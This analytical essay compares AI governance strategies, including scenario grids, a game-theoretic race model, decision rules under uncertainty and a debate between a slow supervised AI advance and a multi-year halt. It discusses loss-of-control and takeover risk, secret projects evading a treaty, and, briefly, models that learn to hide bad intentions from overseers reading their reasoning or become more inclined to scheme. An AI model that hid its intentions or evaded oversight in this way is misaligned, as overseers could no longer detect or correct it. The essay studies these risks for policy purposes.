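Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong answer if the inputs are correlated. For example, governments might cooperate mainly in worlds where alarming accidents had shown alignment to be hard. Suppose alignment is hard in half of possible worlds, and governments cooperate in 30% of those but only 10% of the others. Suppose cooperation also lowers the risk from 70% to 20% where alignment is hard, and from 20% to 2% where it is easy. The average risk is then about 42% in worlds without cooperation and 15.5% in worlds with it, a difference of 26 points. But bringing about cooperation in the worlds that lacked it would lower their risk by 32 points on average. Comparing the two averages understates the benefit because the worlds with cooperation were unusually dangerous to begin with. The same comparison would overstate the benefit if governments cooperated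 mostly where alignment was easy.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a government judging a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, which it can't learn from a single probability of doom. The reader doubted that anyone could define what would happen without safety efforts, since companies try to make AI controllable just to have a product worth selling. Dividing the future into situations helps a little because people then have to state what they are comparing, but they still have to explain why their own work would cause the difference.

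Side effects are easy to leave out of an estimate. In the first example, the research project removed 0.45 points of risk, but that whole benefit would disappear if news of the project's progress reassured politicians and made the agreement 1.2 points less likely. Greenblatt's figures cover only takeover by misaligned AI. At his level B, the US government secures a long lead. If it did so by sabotaging China, his estimate would not include the added risk of war. A funder who worried about war as much as takeover would need to add that risk before comparing level B with level A.

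The largest uncertainty is often how much an effort can achieve. Suppose the campaign in the example could make the agreement 0.02 to 2 points more likely, and the research could cut the risk under the short lead by 0.1 to 3 points. The campaign would then remove between 0.008 and 0.76 points of risk and the research between 0.045 and 1.35, so either could remove more. Comparing the most likely results does not solve the problem. If the campaign had a one in ten chance of making the agreement 15 points more likely and otherwise achieved nothing, it would remove 0.57 points on average and rank above the research, even though the research would do more good nine times out of ten.

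### The case for using numbers anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. They argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. But such a bias may not affect the ranking of strategies. If every risk in the first example were a tenth as large, and the research still removed one part in 45 of the risk under the short lead, the campaign would remove 0.0038 points and the research 0.045, so the research would still be nearly twelve times better.

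The bias would matter a great deal when comparing AI risk reduction with something else. By the calculation in the previous section, a year's delay must remove about 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk to justify the deaths that AI might have prevented. A strategy that seemed to remove five points per year of delay would pass that test easily, but it would fail if the true figure were half a point. Estimates of the total risk therefore matter much more to someone deciding whether to delay AI than to someone choosing between two research projects.

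Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. Two funders who accept the risks in the example but disagree about the campaign can ask each other whether it could shift the probability by more than 1.2 points. If one estimates 3 points and the other 0.1, they disagree about politics, and arguing further about alignment will not bring them closer. Without numbers, both might call a treaty "very valuable but difficult" and not notice that they mean different things. Finding the source of a disagreement may not resolve it, however. A follow-up to the 2022 tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

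*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that forecasts show who predicts AI progress well and can complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and think forecasts of milestones, such as changes in the job market, can be useful because such events happen often enough to test a forecaster. For the same reason, a strategy's early steps are easier to forecast than its final effect. People can check within a year or two whether a campaign got a bill passed, then revise their estimate of what the next campaign could do.

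Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments using these probabilities to justify restrictions, because a government owes the public an explanation that people can examine. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A charity choosing between two grants can reasonably act on a rough guess that would be a poor basis for a law.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. They advise against restricting AI development because they expect restrictions to increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. The objection is sound, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without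 them, and so needs the same kind of support they ask of everyone else.

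## How rankings depend on timelines and alignment difficulty

The ranking of strategies depends on timelines (how soon transformative AI arrives), alignment difficulty, and political will, which Greenblatt grades in levels. A strategy that needs ten years of research is little use if superintelligence arrives in three, and the world gives up a great deal in a long halt if alignment turns out to be easy. People disagree about all three factors, so some planners compare strategies under several sets of assumptions instead of settling on one.

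### Scenario planning

Scenario planning, as Convergence Analysis describes it, starts with a few uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is best. Planners combine possible values of these features into scenarios, work out how each strategy would do in each scenario, and look for one that does well in most of them. If none does, the choice depends on which scenarios are more likely, so planners know what to forecast.

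The economist Anton Korinek considered three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Anthropic considered three levels of alignment difficulty. Combining the two gives nine scenarios and can change people's preferences. Someone who thinks only about timelines might want AGI to take 20 years, but if alignment were easy, the same person might want it in five, because the benefits would come sooner at little risk.

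The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, chose features that could combine in 486 ways, so they considered most of them separately and missed how they interact. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 features with over 15 million combinations, then used an expert survey and a computer to reduce these to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, even though the method is meant to make up for unreliable forecasts. It thinks people can reason through every combination of about four to six features at most. Any grid small enough to use therefore leaves out something important, such as how long an agreement would last.

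### The three-strategy grid of 2024

SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compared three strategies across timelines and alignment difficulty:

- **Cooperative Development:** governments regulate AI companies, and the more careful developers use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous AI spreads.
- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development, builds aligned AI first and uses it to keep everyone else's AI in check.
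- **Global Moratorium:** countries agree to halt or greatly slow the most advanced AI until they can continue safely.

Timelines here are measured by when AI could fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Alignment counts as easy if current training methods are enough, and moderate if it takes methods that are still experimental, such as examining a model's internal workings. It counts as hard if it takes fundamentally new ideas or is impossible.

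| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Hard | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, especially under ten years | Cooperative Development |

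Cooperative Development is the default because it creates the fewest new dangers and governments can easily switch from it to another strategy. But it needs time, because a whole society has to adopt a defence, while an attacker can use a new technology as soon as it works. When time is short, a single national project can act faster and keep dangerous AI out of circulation. If a country starts such a project too early, however, it sets off an arms race that is hard to stop, without gaining a secure lead.

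If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds advanced AI first, because any developer would lose control of it. SammyDMartin and colleagues therefore prefer a moratorium in that case, unless timelines are long. They also prefer one when timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

Their least convincing choice is Cooperative Development when alignment is hard but timelines are long. They argue that decades of research might produce a safer kind of AI, and that a campaign for a moratorium might use up its political support too soon. But if alignment is still unsolved after 15 years, countries will need a moratorium anyway, and MIRI's reasoning implies it will be harder to enforce by then.

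The grid assumes that all three strategies are feasible and start out equally attractive, although its creators think Cooperative Development is the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. Each cell also assumes that planners know which scenario they are in. One reader objected that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, because losing control of AI is so much worse than delaying it. SammyDMartin agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium, but warned that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, because it might mainly slow the developers who would have built defences.

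### How the grid looks in 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, made with several methods, have all moved earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047. These forecasts use different definitions, but taken at face value they cover all three columns of the grid.

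The long-timelines column has the weakest support because it is based on a survey that researchers answered in 2023, before AI could do much to help build its successors. Anyone who relies on having 20 years to develop better institutions needs a reason to trust that survey over the newer forecasts.

Two other assumptions behind the grid are that China might negotiate in good faith and that strong evidence or an alarming incident could persuade governments to slow AI down. There is some support for this in a study by the Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge, which analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO and the African Union. It found that their priorities for governing AI were converging, although it had expected them to divide along geopolitical lines. However, agreeing on priorities requires little of a government. After the attack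 on Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed only on a hotline, but the attack did too little damage to show how they would respond to something worse.

The grid also favours a moratorium in the scenarios with the least time to arrange one. If the AI Futures Project is right about how long monitoring technology takes to prepare and when AI research will be fully automated, governments would have to start preparing by the end of 2027. AI 2040 Plan A fits none of the three strategies, because it slows AI by treaty but lets it keep improving.

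### When pausing is in a country's own interest

Many people reject a moratorium because they think each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses game theory to work out when this is true. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other country gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*.

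In this model, a country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A country that pauses can still win without taking that risk, so "pausing" here is closer to very careful development than to a complete halt.

Suppose the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (the paper's uncertainty parameter, σ, is 0.1). The formulas then give one country these chances:

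| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Safe win | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

If a country's rival pauses, racing increases the country's chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is therefore better if *C*, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good a safe victory is, is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing reduces the country's chance of a safe victory by about 24 points but reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than three, because the rival will probably win and may lose control anyway. Pausing is then better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

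Roussel and colleagues use thresholds like these to distinguish four "worlds". In Preemption (*C* below 1.6 in this example), both countries race. In Trust (between 1.6 and 8.9), each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so inspections and diplomacy can decide the outcome. In Safe Harmony (above 8.9), both pause. In Subversion, which is possible only when one country is ahead, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other races because that is its best chance of catching up. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, Subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

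The 15% figure is less certain than the thresholds make it look. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which the median estimate of extinction risk is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys had no question about how much risk a country adds by racing instead of pausing. The next table shows how the thresholds change with the risk from racing, with the speed gained by racing held constant.

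| Risk if a racing country wins | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | *C* above 6.8 | *C* above 32 |
| 15% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 30% | *C* above 0.3 | *C* above 3.1 |

By this calculation, harder alignment makes pausing more attractive. But in the original model, a country that takes more risk also gains more speed. At a 30% risk, this extra speed raises the threshold for pausing whatever the rival does to about 21. The link between risk and speed could be realistic, because the more work alignment takes, the more time a country saves by skipping it. Harder alignment could therefore make a joint pause more attractive but make it harder for a country to pause alone.

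Pausing becomes easier to justify if winning matters less or if nobody is sure how to build superintelligence. With *W* at 0.7, the thresholds in the main example fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2, instead of changing *W*, lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger is rising. They cite polls, open letters by scientists, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show what governments think in 2026. The model also treats the race as a single decision, but in practice countries watch each other for years and can change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that a country might pause, then race when further safety work seemed less valuable than getting ahead.

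### Choosing without knowing the scenario

Planners have to choose a strategy even if they don't know how hard alignment is. The table shows made-up probabilities that humanity survives under three hypothetical plans, P, Q and R.

| Plan | Easy alignment | Moderate | Hard | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 70% | 20% | 74.2% | 30 points |
| Q | 88% | 74% | 30% | 73.7% | 20 points |
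| R | 70% | 65% | 50% | 65.0% | 25 points |

The expected-value rule compares the plans' probability-weighted averages, as in the earlier calculation of total risk. If alignment has a 1/2 chance of being easy, a 1/3 chance of being moderate and a 1/6 chance of being hard, P has the best average. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, compares only each plan's lowest figure. R ranks first under this rule because its lowest figure is 50%, while the other plans' are 30% and 20%.

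The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result any plan achieves in the same scenario. If alignment is hard, for example, P has a regret of 30 points because R, the best plan in that scenario, does 30 points better. Q has the smallest maximum regret, 20 points, so a planner following this rule would choose Q.

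Someone who trusts the probabilities and only wants humanity to survive should compare strategies by expected value, which here is the overall chance of survival. But the ranking this gives depends on small differences in the probabilities. Moving three percentage points from easy to hard alignment would put Q ahead of P. R would need a much bigger change to have the highest expected value. If the chance of moderate alignment stayed at 1/3, the chance of hard alignment would have to reach about 40%.

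The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it would choose R even if the chance of hard alignment were one in a million. Minimax regret has a different weakness: adding a plan that isn't chosen can change which plan is. Suppose someone proposes plan T, with a 60% chance of survival in every scenario. Q's largest regret rises to 30 points, while R's stays at 25 and T's is 35. The rule now chooses R instead of Q, although the survival chances under Q and R haven't changed.

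When the rules disagree like this, it helps to compare what each choice gains and loses. Choosing Q over P loses half a point on average but gains ten points if alignment is hard, which is a good trade for anyone unsure of the probabilities. Choosing R over Q gains another 20 points if alignment is hard but loses 8.7 points on average, so justifying it requires much more confidence that the danger is high.

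### Waiting for evidence

Planners could also delay the choice until they know more. If they could learn for certain how hard alignment is before choosing among P, Q and R, their average chance of survival would be 80.5% instead of P's 74.2%. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the delay added less than 6.3 percentage points of risk.

Most of that benefit comes from recognising when alignment is hard. A test that revealed only whether alignment was hard would be worth five points. If it detected only 40% of hard cases because some models hid their misalignment, it would be worth two points, assuming it never gave a false alarm.

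Waiting can also remove options. Suppose R is a halt that takes years to prepare, and nobody has prepared it. Planners who learn that alignment is hard must then settle for Q, so even perfect information is worth only three points. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, warns that waiting preserves an option only if there is a secure right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision still to make. Waiting without preparing for a halt fails the first two conditions. Work on inspections and an off switch would at least make a later halt more feasible.

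A climate policy example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, whereas slow learning and the risk of sudden, irreversible change favour early action. This is hard to apply to AI because researchers are learning quickly but AI is changing quickly too.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) separates what people learn by developing a technology from what they learn by waiting. Development can cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper favours a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn, because restraint now makes it possible to halt later. It describes the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, since people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. The point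 about learning is reasonable, but the lack of serious harm so far is little evidence about dangers that only more capable AI could pose.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when to do safety research if nobody knows how productive it will be. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not catch up. In Gan's example, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements instead of measurements, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The risk of catastrophe is 75%.

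The regulator has 30 months, including the permitted delay. At the assumed productivity, safety research would need at least 17 months to make the final model safe enough, even with all of the developer's computing power. If research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months, and no policy could make the model safe enough in the time allowed.

The order of the work also matters, because a developer that does safety research first can use the results to protect every later model, whereas a late pause cannot undo risks already taken. Growth in computing power makes a late start less of a setback. If computing power doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In Gan's example, this approach cuts the risk to 8% even when safety research is only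 just productive enough for the developer to keep both promises. These results depend on earlier safety research still working on later models, and people who expect alignment to be hard doubt that it will.

### Evidence that could change the choice

Sarma and colleagues suggest judging whether timelines are short by tracking how much of AI research is automated and how long a project AI can complete by itself. They would reconsider plans that assume long timelines if AI could finish several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

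Evidence about alignment difficulty is harder to interpret. Convergence Analysis reports that Anthropic would treat the failure of its efforts to make AI safer as a key sign that alignment is very hard. Success would be weaker evidence that alignment is easy, because a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

They also have to decide what happens when the evidence arrives. SammyDMartin and colleagues suggest that governments could agree in advance on a moratorium that starts automatically, for example when AI can fully replace human scientists or when a misaligned AI deliberately kills someone. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that only make people reassess their plans, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy and the right threshold is hard to specify in advance. But the lack of policy change is also a reason for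 automatic triggers, since a promise to reconsider is easy to ignore. The thresholds would have to be low enough to leave time to act, because the first killing by a misaligned AI might be part of a takeover.

Some work is useful whatever the evidence shows. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise and the ability to test AI, and that security measures be planned for the shorter of the plausible timelines. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says governments should start with rules that help people identify and study risks, because governments that wait for enough evidence could become less able to act. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the plan whose assumptions Dickens criticised, says developers need "anytime" safety measures, which they can apply whenever necessary, alongside research that may take many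 years.

Preparation also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution. They also acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines. Governments that take those timelines seriously should therefore start with the preparations they can finish soonest.

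## A halt compared with a slow advance

AI 2040 Plan A lets AI keep improving under supervision, whereas Plan S stops its development for years. After the scenario came out, its authors and readers argued about which plan was better. Most of them already agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should slow its development, so they quickly got to the disagreements that determined which plan they preferred.

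### The case for advancing

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks Plan S would be much better than Plans B, C and D but worse than Plan A. In his preferred version of Plan S, AI stops improving for at least three to five years and then advances much more slowly than under Plan A, which takes about ten years to reach superintelligence.

His main reason is deal decline, in which the agreement dissolves or becomes much less effective. He puts the chance of this at roughly 35% to 40% within five years, split about equally between the two outcomes, and says the estimate is very uncertain. If the agreement dissolved after three years, people under Plan A would have spent that time using better AI to do alignment research and make better decisions. Under Plan S, they would be better off than if they had never slowed down, but would have got much less useful work out of AI.

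Lifland also guesses that decline is more likely under Plan S, because better AI could help people invent technology that stabilises the agreement, such as reliable lie detectors, the scenario's main example. He is not confident about this guess, since AI progress could also be destabilising.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the length of the delay. Solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, which would be possible within a decade only with AI's help. Work on weaker models may also be irrelevant to later ones. If researchers had paused to study safety before the transformer was invented, they might have had to discard most of their results. A verified agreement also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in readable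 text, and make up the lost performance with more chips.

The same co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-run ten-year Plan A, 50% under a crude ten-year slowdown that also holds back safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The first two estimates compare a good version of one approach with a bad version of another, so they don't show that Plan A is better than Plan S. The 95% estimate also assumes that the agreement lasts. If the agreement had a 50% chance of failing, and failure meant the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the estimate would fall to about 58%.

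### The case for stopping

Lifland concedes that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and so harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, someone is more likely to misjudge the danger, let AI improve too fast and cause a catastrophe. If deal decline were very unlikely, he would consider the plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want people to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous during a halt.

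Several readers thought he underestimated the advantage of Plan S's simplicity. One summarised the plan as a rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep deciding which safety cases (developers' arguments that a system is safe enough) are sound, and nobody yet knows how to write rules for that. This reader thought Plan A made sense only if governments became surprisingly competent. Human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power show that societies can hold back a technology, but no government expected cloning to decide which country would dominate the world.

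Another reader, responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement, doubted that Plan A's regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and had much more faith in governments' ability to control chips and factories. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an offshore data centre harming fish, and it is also dealing with complaints about bias and persuasion. By the time it contacts the Indian regulator, companies elsewhere have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the new models may be slightly more inclined to scheme. The president would have to threaten other countries over a small change in a technical score, while also dealing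 with a war and an environmental conference.

The story is invented, but Plan A's regulators really could make a series of individually reasonable decisions and still let AI become too dangerous. A ban on new models is easier to apply because regulators don't need to know how dangerous each model is. MIRI's draft shows that a halt still involves some difficult judgements, such as which research to forbid.

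A third critic doubted that Plan A would produce the useful work Lifland expects. In this critic's experience, alignment research is not limited by the things AI is good at or is on course to become good at. Plan A also needs dozens of companies to apply the best safety methods every time for years. The critic expected some of them to train models against their written reasoning, a mistake OpenAI and Anthropic have already made. Overseers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so penalising what it contains can teach a model to hide those intentions.

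The same critic thought that advancing might weaken the agreement by abandoning a natural stopping point. "No new models" is a line everyone can recognise. Once governments cross it, they have no equally obvious place to stop, and each can argue for going a little further.

Defenders of Plan A reply that a halt only postpones the hard judgements. One pointed out that if an international body starts approving new AI after a halt, the world is more or less back in Plan A. Supporters of a halt answer that by then people will know more and will have stopped treating new models as routine. One reader wanted a halt of several years to break the industry's momentum, whereas Plan A begins with a full pause of only about one year.

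Some of the disagreement is about values. One participant thought Plan S might be slightly worse at preventing extinction but better at preventing permanent disempowerment, because it gives people more chances to take that danger seriously. Someone who cares mostly about survival could accept this prediction and still choose Plan A.

### How long the agreement would last

Lifland's five-year estimate seems to conflict with another figure from the project. If the chance of decline is the same every year, 35% to 40% in five years means about 8% to 10% a year, and 1 − 0.65² to 1 − 0.60², or about 58% to 64%, over ten years. But one of the scenario's authors, replying to a reader, put the chance of decline before 2040 at about 50%. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario authors' own analysis gives roughly 48% within ten years.

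The estimates are compatible if the yearly chance of failure falls over time. An agreement that had survived five years would need a 13% to 23% chance of failing in the next five, or about 3% to 5% a year. The chance could fall because monitoring improves or governments get used to cooperating. The average chance among surviving agreements could also fall without any agreement becoming safer. Suppose half of possible agreements are fragile, with a 70% chance of failing in any five-year period, and half are sturdy, with a 5% chance. About 38% of all agreements then fail within five years and 50% within ten, because most agreements that survive the first five years are sturdy.

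The two figures may also differ because of rounding, or because the lower one refers to Plan A and the higher one to slowdowns in general. But Lifland and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cite the same analysis, so a falling yearly chance is the most likely explanation.

The difference matters most for a long halt. If the chance of failure stays at 9% a year, an agreement has only a 6% chance of lasting 30 years. In the example with fragile and sturdy agreements, the chance is 37%. If some agreements are sturdy, a planner who applied Lifland's five-year figure to every later period would therefore be much too pessimistic about Plan S.

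Friedman argues that monitoring can detect violations but cannot give a country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as leaders and relative power change. This is a problem for any long agreement, but it may be worse for Plan A, which lets China catch up and radically changes both countries' economies. Lifland's guess that a halt would be less stable could therefore easily be wrong.

### Secret projects

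*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. *Additional research for Plan A*, a co-author's list of open questions, says that members of the team had different intuitions about such projects. A reader there quotes Plan A's 80% interval for the diversion as 0.1% to 1.4%. The 1.5% assumed in *Introducing Plan A* is therefore cautious by the team's own estimates.

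One author estimates a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk at about 20%, but that figure also covers a project that is on course to overtake everyone else and so forces the other countries to react. The 20% is also an overall judgement, which may allow for errors in the project's calculations. The co-author considers decline the bigger danger, because it is much more likely than a successful secret project and its consequences are only slightly less bad.

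A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat even with little hope of success, because the agreement would slow America down either way. But China would get that benefit by complying too, so it is a reason to sign the agreement, not to cheat on it.

A secret project of a given size might be more dangerous under Plan S. A government with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little while legal AI was far ahead of it, but it could overtake everyone during a halt. In one author's example, negotiations over how to restart AI drag on until 2040. By then, a secret project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and is only a few years from automating AI research. A supporter of the halt replied that most AI chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that its rivals would then bomb it. The reply is stronger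 if governments have also closed the factories that could supply replacement chips.

### What a breakdown would do

Lifland's argument concerns how much useful work people finish before the agreement breaks down. Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), considers how dangerous the breakdown would be. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

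These times are probably too short. One reader pointed out that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a developer has, so other delays would become more important. It is also unclear how much the speed of the explosion matters compared with how much people know about alignment when it starts, and by 2040 they might know far more than they do now. But even an explosion that lasted a few weeks would leave governments little time to notice that something was wrong.

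Davidson points out that if countries responded to cheating as Plan A intends, by destroying each other's data centres, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because a cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly. He worries most that a government would hesitate, when a delay of a few days could be fatal. He leans towards something like Plan A*, which restricts chips instead of algorithms, but is not sure this would be safer.

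Plan S could still have this problem. Kokotajlo's version lets companies keep building data centres, and a reader of the announcement warned that if the number of chips keeps growing and research into better ones continues, the halt could be worse than useless once it ends. The reader would instead ban that research and reduce the number of chip factories.

Another wanted to dismantle the whole supply chain and expected that a return to advanced AI would then take 10 to 20 years. MIRI considered this option and rejected it. Governments could use those years to negotiate again. One of the scenario's authors thought this version of Plan S might be at least as good as Plan A. This version considerably weakens Lifland's main argument, because the race would no longer resume as soon as the agreement ended.

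### Using the delay to enhance human intelligence

Some supporters of a halt want it to last decades because they hope to make people more intelligent before anyone builds superintelligence. One reader suggested that humanity might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. In that case, a few more years of work by today's researchers would achieve little. Smarter researchers might solve the problem or find a better alternative to building superintelligence.

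Kokotajlo, who had left enhancement out of Plan S, answered that it was only one way for the world to become better prepared. Others include improving public debate and requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe. Enhanced people might also race to superintelligence, and do it faster. Many of the people building AI at OpenAI and Anthropic are already highly intelligent. He thought that raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points, would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly, and was still very unlikely within 60.

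The reader replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop those who raced. If a much less intelligent population would have been worse at noticing the danger, a more intelligent one should be better. This is plausible for large differences in intelligence, but it does not resolve Kokotajlo's doubt about small ones. A modest increase might make people better at building AI before it made them wiser about whether to build it.

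The plan may not require enhancing the whole population. A few thousand exceptional researchers could make a large difference to alignment. Other participants thought genetic changes to embryos could probably increase intelligence enough in one generation. One of them, who works on enhancement, expects the technology to work within a couple of decades but now thinks enhancing adults is a lot harder. The first enhanced children would then need about 20 years to grow up.

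Even this faster route therefore takes about 40 years. An agreement with a constant 9% yearly chance of decline has a 2% chance of lasting that long, while one with a 1% yearly chance has a 67% chance. Enhancement is a good reason to prefer a halt only if governments can make the halt very durable, or if dismantling the chip supply gives them time to repair the agreement.

### Where the preference flips

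A model with invented inputs shows how these cruxes interact. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without an agreement. Plan A lasts 10 years and removes 20% of the remaining risk each year. Plan S lasts 30 years and removes 7% of the remaining risk each year, because researchers have less help from AI. If each plan runs to the end, the risk falls to 6.4% under Plan A and 6.8% under Plan S.

At the end of each year, the agreement fails with probability *h*. The race then resumes, with the risk at whatever level safety work has reached. If *g* is the share of risk left after each year's work, *T* is the planned number of years and *q* = (1 − *h*)*g*, the average risk is:

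60% × [*hg*(1 − *q*^*T*)/(1 − *q*) + *q*^*T*]

Plan A also has a chance, *M*, that regulators fatally misjudge a new system. Its total risk is *M* plus (1 − *M*) times the result of the formula. The last column shows the value of *M* at which the plans are equally good; above that value, Plan S is better.

| Yearly chance of decline | Plan A, before misjudgement | Plan S | Break-even *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
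| 0% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 7.9% | 11.5% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 10.7% | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 24.8% | 13.4% |
| 9% | 17.7% | 32.9% | 18.4% |

If the yearly chance of decline is 9%, which is close to Lifland's estimate, Plan A is better unless *M*, the extra chance of a fatal misjudgement, is above about 18%. If the agreement cannot fail, an *M* of half a percent is enough to make Plan S better. If *M* is 10%, Plan A becomes better than Plan S when the yearly chance of decline rises above about 3%. If that yearly chance starts at 9% and falls to 4% after five years, roughly as the ten-year estimate implies, the break-even *M* is about 14%.

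The result depends even more on whether AI speeds up safety research. If Plan A removed only 7% of the remaining risk each year, as Plan S does, Plan S would be better whatever the chance of decline, even with no risk of misjudgement. With *h* at 9% and *M* at 10%, safety research has to go about twice as fast under Plan A as under Plan S for Plan A to do better.

Davidson's concern can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the extra chips make the risk after a breakdown 1.5 times as high under Plan A, with *h* still at 9%. The break-even *M* then falls from 18% to 10%. If the extra chips double the risk, the plans are about equal even when regulators never make a fatal mistake.

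So far both plans have had the same chance of decline, but Plan S's could be lower if critics are right that a clear stopping point makes a halt more stable. With *M* at 10% and a 9% yearly chance of decline for Plan A, Plan S would be better if its yearly chance were below about 5.5%. Secret projects would add to these yearly rates, by about one or two percentage points if the chance over ten years is 10% to 20%, though the figure for a halt could be higher or lower.

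### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The best evidence concerns the number of chips, although smuggling makes it uncertain what share is hidden. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so estimates of how much faster one would be with more chips are extrapolations.

There is only weak evidence for the chance of decline. One participant in the debate says that such agreements often broke down in role-playing exercises, but players' behaviour is a poor guide to how often governments would abandon an agreement. Whether a halt would be more stable than a slow advance is almost entirely a matter of judgement.

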